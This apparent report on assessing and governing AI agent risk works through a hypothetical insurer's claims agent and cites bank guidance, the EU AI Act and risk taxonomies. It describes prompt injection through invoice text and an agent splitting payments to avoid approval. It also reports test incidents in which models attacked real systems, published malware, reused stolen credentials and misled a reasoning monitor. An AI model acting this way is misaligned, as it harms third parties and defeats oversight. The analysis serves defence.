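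The framework therefore ends with a risk matrix and a worst-score rule, and has some of the weaknesses of both. At the lowest severity, for example, events with a 2% chance and a 90% chance both get a risk level of 4. Keeping the highest estimates is a reasonable precaution when looking for disasters, but the insurer would overstate expected losses if it used those estimates to decide how much to spend on a control. Besides the final number, the output includes every scenario, the assumptions behind it and a count of scenarios in each cell of the matrix.

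The severity scale also doesn't suit the insurer. Its lowest level starts at $10 million in damage or one death, so the $5 million fraud would fall below it. The insurer can still use the method with its own loss bands, but it has to use the same period for every scenario. A 1% chance each month is about 11% over a year, which falls in a higher likelihood band.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that much of the result is judgement. Test results can support some steps. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, the assessor can use this as partial evidence for the chance of a bypass in real use. But for steps that involve society's response, assessors most often use structured expert opinion, and for new or rare events there may be no record to check the answer against, whereas nuclear engineers have failure records for pumps and valves. They say that another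 team might not reproduce the same risk levels exactly, and that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously distort them. The framework makes the reasoning visible so that others can dispute it, but it has no track record of accurate predictions, and its workbook was still an early version in initial user testing.

### A rating for the claims agent

The insurer could rate the claims agent "high risk" under the worst-score rule and use that rating only to set the minimum controls. Below the rating, the report should show managers the main scenarios, each with its expected monthly loss, the loss in a very bad month, the supporting evidence and any cause it shares with other scenarios. An entry for mass fraud might read "$50,000 expected monthly loss, $5 million in a very bad month, based mostly on judgement, and more likely when handlers are busy".

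Both parts are necessary because different changes affect them. If the insurer introduced the daily limit and detected fraud within three days, the largest loss in the table would fall by about 96%, but the agent would still be "high risk". If it connected the agent to a second payment system with no limit, the tier would again stay the same, but the possible loss could be much larger.

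## Deciding, assigning responsibility and setting triggers for reassessment

The insurer's managers still have to decide whether to use the claims agent after it is rated "high risk". They can deploy a system, deploy it with limits, delay it until they know more, or reject it. They have the same choices for a system already in use, like the claims agent, but delaying it means suspending it while people do its work.

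### From a rating to a decision

Managers should set their tolerances before they see the results, or they may adjust the tolerances to fit a system they already want. Suppose the insurer will accept an expected loss of up to $100,000 a month from wrong decisions and a loss of up to $500,000 from any one fraud. The table compares the current agent with the same agent under two controls: handlers take all complex claims, and the payment software enforces a daily limit.

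| Measure | Tolerance | Now | With both controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected monthly loss from wrong decisions | $100,000 | $212,000 | $92,000, plus the cost of handlers' own mistakes |
| Loss from one mass fraud | $500,000 | $5 million | About $200,000, if staff notice within three days |

Based on these figures, the insurer should keep the agent only if the limits stay in place. The margin on wrong decisions is thin, because 20 handler mistakes a month, at $400 each, would eliminate it.

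The two controls also affect each other. If complex claims cost the same on average as the rest, removing them from the agent's work would reduce its daily payments from $133,000 to about $107,000. A daily limit of $200,000 would then leave room for about $93,000 in false payments each day, and a three-day fraud could cost about $280,000. Lowering the limit to $173,000 would bring the possible three-day loss back to about $200,000.

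Delay makes sense when a missing fact could change the decision and somebody can find it out by a set date. For example, the insurer doesn't yet know whether the agent offers customers in some districts less for the same damage. It could have handlers make all the offers until it has compared the agent's offers across districts. Rejection is the right choice if no affordable control brings the risk within tolerance, or if the insurer can't get evidence it needs, such as notice when the supplier changes the model.

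### Who accepts the residual risk

One named person should accept the remaining risk. That person needs the authority to stop the agent and responsibility for the budget that would cover the loss, and shouldn't earn a bonus for launching the agent. At the insurer, this might be the chief operating officer. A committee can advise, but if it accepts the risk, no individual has to act when the figures get worse.

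The risk acceptance should be specific enough that people can tell when it no longer applies. For example, it could cover "up to $92,000 a month from wrong decisions and $200,000 from one fraud, for version 7 of the model with its current tools and permissions, until 31 March". If the insurer then gives the agent a new tool, the acceptance doesn't cover the changed system.

A manager can accept losses only on the insurer's behalf. Customers who receive too little haven't agreed to bear that loss, so the record should state how the insurer will find them and pay them the shortfall. If the comparison of districts reveals unlawful discrimination, the insurer has to correct it, whatever its tolerance for financial loss.

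### The register entries

The table has one entry for each dimension. A real register would name a person in the second column rather than a job title, because a post can stay vacant for months.

| Risk | Owner | Control | Threshold | Events that force a reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: the agent misjudges damage | Head of claims | Handlers decide all complex claims | 40 or more errors in a monthly sample of 1,000 of the agent's decisions | New model version; new type of claim; a storm or a jump in repair prices |
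| Integration: text in an attachment hijacks the agent | Head of IT security | Access only to the current customer's record; daily limit of $173,000 | Any test attack that opens another customer's record or gets past the limit | New tool, data source or permission; a reported flaw in a similar product |
| Autonomy: the agent splits a payment to avoid approval | Head of payments | The software applies the $1,000 limit to each claim's total | Any claim with more than $1,000 paid and no approval, according to the bank's records | Higher payment limit; new instructions or performance target |
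| Learning: a retrained version copies past overpayments | Head of data science | Handlers check the labels; staff remove suspected fraud and split payments | Average payment more than 1% above the handlers' on the same test claims | Every retraining; discovery of fraud in old training data |

Each risk's owner can change the thing that would go wrong. For example, the head of payments can have the payment software altered, while the head of claims could only request the change.

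An assessor can look for ideas for controls in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's repository of safeguards, which had 2,206 entries in November 2026. As with MIT's list of risks, the number of entries on a subject reflects only how much people have written about it, so the insurer still has to measure its own controls.

A threshold should balance false alarms against missed problems. Without the complex claims, the agent should make about 29 errors in a monthly sample of 1,000 decisions. A threshold of 40 errors would then cause a false alarm about one month in 40. A threshold of 35 would cause one about every seven months, and staff might stop taking the alarms seriously. A threshold of 40 is still low enough to catch a serious decline. If the true error rate rose to 5.3%, the sample would reach 40 errors about 97% of the time.

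The threshold for split payments can be a single case, because the software is supposed to make them impossible and even one would mean the control had failed.

Each entry also needs an action and someone with the authority to take it at any hour. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but staff let the test continue. The insurer could decide in advance that if a payment is split, all automatic payments stop until the head of payments restarts them.

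Stopping the agent doesn't help customers it has already treated wrongly. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), US bank examiners may check whether a bank has identified everyone affected by an AI error, worked out each person's loss and had somebody independent confirm that the repayments are complete. If the monthly sample shows that the agent undervalues water damage, the insurer should therefore look for every water damage claim it has undervalued since the error began, including those where nobody appealed.

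### What to repeat after a change

Repeating the whole assessment after every change would be so slow that staff would be tempted not to report changes. The insurer can instead decide how much to reassess based on the change.

| Change | What to repeat, at minimum |
|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model version | All tests, before the insurer switches to it |
| The agent gets a new tool, data source or permission | The table of connections, the hijacking tests, the tests for unauthorised actions and the estimate of the largest loss |
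| The insurer raises a payment limit or sets a new target | The tests for unauthorised actions and the estimate of the largest loss |
| The insurer retrains the agent | The tests for accuracy, hijacking, unauthorised actions and memorisation |
| The agent starts to handle car insurance claims | Everything, beginning with the system description |
| The claims team loses staff | The test of how many planted errors handlers catch |

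The last change doesn't touch the agent at all, but it weakens a control on which the decision depends.

Most of these changes already pass through change control, so the insurer can add a question to the request form asking whether the change affects the agent's model, instructions, tools, permissions, data, memory, use or human checks. The measured thresholds have to cover what change control misses, such as a storm or a supplier's unannounced update. An end date on the acceptance requires a new assessment even if the changes that build up over time each seemed too small to justify one.

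### How responsibility falls between departments

Suppose the agent pays a false claim because of a hidden sentence in an invoice. The IT department finds that the servers and software worked. The security team finds no malware or stolen password. The claims department didn't make the decision, and the purchasing department reviewed the supplier only for outages and data storage. Each department has done its usual job, and none has to fix the problem.

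US banks have faced a similar gap since 17 April 2026, when three supervisors replaced model risk guidance from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the new text jointly. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't apply such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, though it still covers older kinds of AI, such as a model that scores transactions for fraud.

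A single bank payment could therefore pass through some software that the guidance covers and some that it doesn't. A statistical model might score the transaction for fraud, an AI agent might read the score and decide what to do, and a set of fixed rules might release the money. The guidance would cover only the statistical model. If the bank's model risk team reviews only what the guidance covers, the bank has to decide which other department will review the agent.

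The agencies say they left out generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". That is a sensible reason not to apply detailed rules written for statistical models, but it doesn't suggest that the systems are safe. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, agrees that the old framework didn't fit large language models and argues that the danger is removing it without a replacement.

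However, according to the same footnote, a bank's wider risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover, including these excluded systems. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

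Bank supervisors have also kept asking about AI. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June 2026, cites unnamed sources who said supervisors were asking about suppliers, client data and "kill switches". By October they were asking about limits on agents, approval of agents' actions and ways to shut agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank that had made nobody responsible for its agents would struggle to answer these questions.

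In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June, Reuters still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by the end of November. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* covers a different request, from the FDIC alone, about how it examines banks' technology.

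The new guidance also leaves more for each bank to decide. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the 2011 version called for a review of each model at least once a year and annual approval of the policies by the board or its delegates. The 2026 version sets no interval and calls in general terms for clear roles and accountability. Neither approach by itself would be enough for the claims agent, because an annual review would miss most of its quarterly versions and a rule with no interval works only if somebody has defined the events that trigger a review.

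The guidance's idea of "effective challenge" is worth borrowing for AI agents. It means criticism from people who have the expertise to find a problem, enough independence to report it and enough influence to get it fixed. A junior analyst in the insurer's data science team might have the expertise but would be criticising their own manager's work.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026, when it announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework creates no new requirements and doesn't bind insurers, but several of its ideas are useful to them.

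The OCC (2026) tells examiners to give less weight to a system's technical sophistication than to what could happen if it failed, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the most serious of four sample tiers covers partly or fully autonomous uses with a high impact on consumers or finances. An agent that pays claims without approval would probably belong in that tier.

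The framework also suggests that banks define an agent's boundaries in testable terms. According to a passage that Mayer Brown quotes, activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". This standard would settle an argument the insurer is likely to have. If the claims agent splits an $1,800 payment that the customer was owed in full, the claims department may see no problem because the total is right, but by the OCC's standard the agent has still defeated a control.

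Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to add up their AI risk across categories. This prevents a bank from recording the same loss twice, for example as both an AI risk and a compliance risk. But it could also hide a pattern, because if one agent causes a small compliance problem, a small fraud and a few late payments, three departments may each record a minor issue. One remedy, which Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) mentions, is a complete inventory of AI uses with an accountable owner for each. The insurer could add a rule that the owner of the claims agent is responsible for any failure until another department accepts responsibility in writing.

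Greenberg Traurig points out that a bank remains accountable for AI inside a product it buys, including a model its supplier gets from a company the bank has no contract with. The insurer should ask its supplier whose model the product uses, and make a switch to another company's model a trigger for reassessment.

### The EU's legal duty

In the EU, Article 9 of the AI Act makes risk management a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. They must manage risk throughout a system's life, test the system against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and judge the residual risk acceptable. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The list includes pricing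 and risk assessment for life and health insurance, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that handles household claims.

Fina, in *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework*, argues that Article 9 assumes a defined purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses and a manageable range of possible harms. All three assumptions fail for a general-purpose agent that does whatever its user asks. The objection applies less to the claims agent, whose purpose can be stated in one sentence, but even a narrow agent can get round a limit in a way nobody foresaw. Fina proposes rating each risk by how it affects an agent's autonomy, real-world impact, pursuit of goals and range of tasks. The article illustrates the method with one example, emotional attachment to simulated characters, and gives no evidence that the method finds risks others miss.

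### NIST's plans for its guidance

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework, so a risk register that cites the framework should give the edition.

NIST is also working on how organisations should respond to AI incidents. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the publication of the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to cybersecurity incidents with a part on attacks against AI systems. NIST is also considering a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The plan has no deadlines.

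The division makes sense because the security team has to remove the attacker and close the way in after an attack, whereas a malfunction may involve no attacker, so somebody has to correct the system itself. But the second part may not help the insurer much. Slides from the workshop, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, describe its scope as harm "particularly to national security and public safety", and an overpaid claim is a very different kind of harm.

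The insurer also can't tell at first which kind of incident it has. A burst of false payments could come from a hijacked agent, a bad retraining or a faulty database link, and if staff have to choose the right department before reporting them, the payments will continue while they decide. The insurer should have one place to report any problem with the agent, and the person on duty should be able to stop payments before anyone knows the cause. That person should also save the agent's inputs, outputs and tool records immediately, since investigators will need them. These records contain customers' private data, so the insurer has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

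## Where the categories help and where they mislead

The category a risk is given in the risk register usually determines who owns it and what they try to fix. If the category is wrong, the wrong department may look for the cause, so the assessor needs to know how far to trust the categories.

### The case for a taxonomy

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and strongly recommend taxonomies to companies that want to build AI as capable as people. They see several benefits:

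- *Fewer blind spots.* An assessor working from memory will probably think of wrong payments, but may not think of customer emails that the model has memorised.
- *A shared understanding.* The head of claims may call a split payment a mistake while the head of IT security calls it a breach. A common definition of autonomy risk helps them see that they are discussing the same problem.
- *Support for other techniques.* In the fishbone method, for example, a team starts with a failure and repeatedly asks why it happened. A taxonomy supplies the branches to explore, so a team investigating an overpayment would look for causes under each of the four dimensions.

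Taxonomies also take a long time to create (Google DeepMind's list of language-model risks had 23 authors) and are rarely complete. Koessler and Schuett recommend keeping at least two that complement each other and reviewing them regularly, such as every three or six months. They base their claims about the benefits of taxonomies mostly on an international risk standard and don't measure how many risks a taxonomy catches. Their advice concerns catastrophic risks, but the reasons for it apply just as well to an insurer, which can avoid most of the work by using published lists.

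### Causes mixed with harms

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) criticises MIT's repository for not cleanly separating causes from effects. The repository's domain taxonomy lists AI system failures and limitations as one domain, but these can cause harm in any of the others.

Suppose the claims agent undervalues water damage in one district. An assessor could record this as both a model failure and discrimination, and so count the same loss twice. Another might record it only as discrimination, so the entry would show who was harmed but omit the fault that needs repair.

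Gipiškis and colleagues propose one taxonomy for harms and another for the sources of risk. The insurer's register makes a similar split, with a heading for the cause and an impact column for the harm. But the four dimensions are not purely causes. Learning risk includes the exposure of training data, which is a harm, and autonomy risk describes what an agent did, which can have several causes. The assessor should therefore write the suspected cause beside the heading.

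### One incident under four headings

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

Each model had to find a piece of secret text on a simulated network. It was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The models got into real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

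- Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that had the same name as a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, its written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real, but it didn't stop.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in.
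- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

An assessor could put this disclosure under any of the four dimensions, and each leads to a different repair.

| Heading | Why it fits | What the assessor would fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The models misjudged whether systems were real | Test whether the model can tell real systems from simulated ones | Opus 4.7 continued after it had recognised a real system |
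| Integration | The test environment had a connection the task didn't need | Block the connection, check it before every test, and set requirements for the supplier | The models could attack again through another connection |
| Autonomy | The models attacked organisations that nobody had chosen as targets | State which systems are in scope, and stop any run that leaves them | The connection would still be open, and the tendency would still be there |
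| Learning | Training may have taught the models to explain away signs of danger | Find and correct the training tasks responsible | The connection would stay open while engineers looked for the cause |

Public descriptions differed too. Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of the test environment, while Anthropic said they had used an open path. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the events to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration.

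Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment in the models, but it revised this view six weeks later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, and identifies two problems in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic also says its claims about what the models believed were too strong, because they were based only on what the models had written.

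Some of the evidence came from restarting the models at points in the original records, with some details changed. Stronger signs that the environment was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions about scope might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident but done little about the Mythos 5 one. An assessor who filed all the incidents under one heading would miss this difference.

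The evidence for learning risk is weaker. Anthropic searched its training data and found no definitive root cause. Some training records contained biased reasoning, but it didn't become more common as training went on. An assessor should record training as a suspected cause and keep looking.

The sorting rule used for the claims agent puts the loss under integration risk, because blocking the internet connection would most directly have prevented it. Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But if the assessor records only that cause, nobody is responsible for dealing with the models' behaviour. Each additional cause in the row therefore needs its own owner and correction.

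### Ordinary security failures or something new?

Some people consider AI incidents ordinary security failures, and much of this case supports that view. Someone left a connection open, nobody monitored the tests closely enough, and the victims had weak passwords. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the break-in. TechRadar's article on victims of rogue agents points out that, for the victim, such an event is an intrusion. It recommends treating an agent as "an identity with credentials", which security teams already know how to restrict and monitor.

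Others argue that autonomy changes the nature of the failure. An ordinary program connected to the internet by mistake usually does nothing with the connection. Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, failed, and then found a free email provider that didn't require a phone number. No engineer wrote those steps or chose the security company as a victim, and neither did anyone else.

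The model also made a difference. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

Misconfiguration can't explain every case either. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes Anthropic's own incidents from those at AISI, in which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

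Autonomy can also weaken a control. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after a run. It found that the software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions during a run, reliably caught this behaviour. An organisation should therefore also have a check that does not rely on the agent's explanations, such as an alarm for any connection to an outside address.

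Familiar controls would have stopped most of the harm, so the first view is right about much of the remedy. But the second view is right about the assessment, because the damage an open connection can do depends on what the system does with it. An assessor might reasonably give a low impact score to a test machine with no sensitive data and an accidental internet connection, but that score would be too low if the machine ran a capable agent. The insurer has the same problem if a test copy of the claims agent can reach its live payment system.

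These incidents come from one company's security tests, in which the models had instructions to attack and ran without their usual safeguards, so they don't show what most AI failures are like. The claims agent's most common failure is misjudging a claim, usually without an intruder or an unauthorised action.

### Complete checklists with missing risks

Gipiškis and colleagues designed their catalogue to work as a checklist, but they warn against assuming it is exhaustive. An assessor who has filled in every row may still have missed a risk, either because the list omits it or because the test for a row was too narrow.

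Anthropic had both problems. Its tests before release had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and couldn't be solved within its scope. Its first search for incidents covered 141,006 runs but missed a set that also had internet access, which included the fourth incident. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to quit the task. When it couldn't, it broke into someone else's machine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

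A narrow test can also make a risk look smaller than it is. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives an example from published tests of an early version of GPT-4. The testers put email addresses in the model's input and checked whether it would reveal them. It revealed none when they simply asked, 51% after they showed it one example of a model disclosing an address, and 84% after three. A checklist entry that reads "privacy leakage: tested, none found" could rest on the first result alone.

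Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for a company that audits AI systems, list the ways each risk can occur and attach tests to each. If they have no test for one, such as one customer's data appearing in another customer's session, they leave the space beside it empty. The insurer can do the same in its register, so that people notice which tests are missing and write them. If the register has only a tick beside "privacy", people may assume that the work is finished.

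Even a list written with agents in mind can fall behind what developers see. For Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, a study from June, researchers interviewed 35 IBM developers who build products with AI agents. They identified ten risks and compared them with IBM's own atlas, which did not fully capture three:

- *Policy violation* (8 developers). An agent breaks the rules its developers gave it. One developer said that constraints on an agent "are not really constraints".
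- *Compounding errors* (7 developers). Mistakes accumulate as work passes between models, tools and other agents.
- *Compounding latency* (4 developers). Each added tool or step makes the agent slower.

The first belongs under autonomy risk and the second mostly under integration risk. The third is easy to miss even in a traditional assessment, because a slow agent still counts as available. These numbers count only the developers who raised each risk, so they don't show how common the risks are. All the developers worked for one company, and they had already filled in a questionnaire based on the atlas, which may have steered them towards risks listed there.

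Lee and colleagues also found that developers paid more attention to risks that threatened the product than to wider effects, such as job losses. The four dimensions have a similar bias because they start with the system, so the assessor should also ask about its wider effects.

- *Could somebody use the system to do harm while it works properly?* A manager could tell the claims agent to write letters that discourage customers from appealing. The agent would be following its instructions accurately, so none of the four headings would apply.
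- *What happens if many organisations do the same thing?* If several insurers license a model that undervalues older houses, the owners can't escape the problem by changing insurer.
- *Which other automated systems react to this one?* Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, a brief stock market collapse that came partly from interactions between trading programs, each working as intended. In the insurer's case, a builder's software might learn that quotes just below $1,000 get paid fastest. The insurer's next retraining could then teach the agent that such quotes are normal.

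### Describing a risk by its attributes

Describing several attributes of a risk is one way to avoid forcing it into a single category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) proposes seven attributes. The table applies them to the package that Mythos 5 uploaded. The classifications are an interpretation.

| Attribute | Question | The Mythos 5 package |
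|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did someone intend the harm? | No, although the model had instructions to attack a fictional target |
| Competency | Did the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? | Both: it built working malware and misjudged where it was |
| Entity | Did the risk come from people, an AI or both? | Both: people left the connection open and the model used it |
| Polarity | Did one agent cause it, or several interacting? | One |
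| Linearity | Was there a direct chain of events, or did feedback and complex interactions matter? | Mostly a direct chain |
| Reach | Did the harm affect only those involved, or outsiders too? | Outsiders |
| Order | Was it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | Direct: the model stole credentials |

Chin links many of the possible answers to measures, such as analysing the causes of failure for an unintentional risk, or mapping the connections between agents when several interact. The attributes also cover much of what the four dimensions miss. Intent covers misuse, polarity covers interactions, and reach and order cover effects on other people.

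The method still depends on judgement. The competency row needed the answer "both", which isn't one of Chin's options. Chin also classifies the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as affecting mainly those involved, but most victims of an attack would have no connection with the AI system or its user, so another assessor could easily choose the opposite. The paper covers only catastrophic risks and doesn't test whether people apply the attributes consistently.

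The seven attributes would also make poor headings, because six have two options and one has three, which gives 192 combinations (2⁶ × 3), far more than the insurer has risks. It would be simpler to keep the four dimensions as headings and add columns for intent, reach and the number of systems involved. The insurer could then filter the register for every risk that harms outsiders, whatever its cause.

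### Testing whether two assessors agree

Any team can check whether different people understand its categories the same way by having two assessors separately sort the same 50 past incidents into the four dimensions, using identical written descriptions. Some incidents can come from the team's own records and others from a public source such as the AI Incident Database. The team should count incidents rather than news reports, because that database attaches 16 reports to a single entry about Anthropic's tests.

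Suppose the assessors agree on 35 of the 50, or 70%. Some of that agreement could be luck. If each of them puts 40% of incidents under integration, 30% under model, 20% under autonomy and 10% under learning, they would agree by chance on:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, or 30%

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 70% they achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

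kappa = (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70 = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By a common convention 0.57 is "moderate", but with only 50 incidents the true value could be from about 0.4 to 0.75. Kappa also depends on the mix of incidents. If most were of one kind, so that chance alone would produce 60% agreement, the same 35 matches would give a kappa of only 0.25.

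This result shows that the assessors share some understanding of the categories but often disagree, so the insurer shouldn't let one person's choice of category decide who investigates. It doesn't show that either assessor is right, even where they agree. Both might have filed Anthropic's incidents under integration because they had read the same press release. The result also can't reveal a missing category, because the instructions make the assessors put every incident in an existing one, so it would help to let them answer "none of these".

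The 15 disagreements are more useful than the kappa. If ten of them are between integration and autonomy, the team should rewrite the rule that separates the two and test it on new incidents, since the assessors may remember their discussion of the old ones. Each assessor should also write down what they would fix first. If they choose different categories but the same fix, the disagreement may do little harm. If they choose the same category but different fixes, the category is probably too broad to guide the work.
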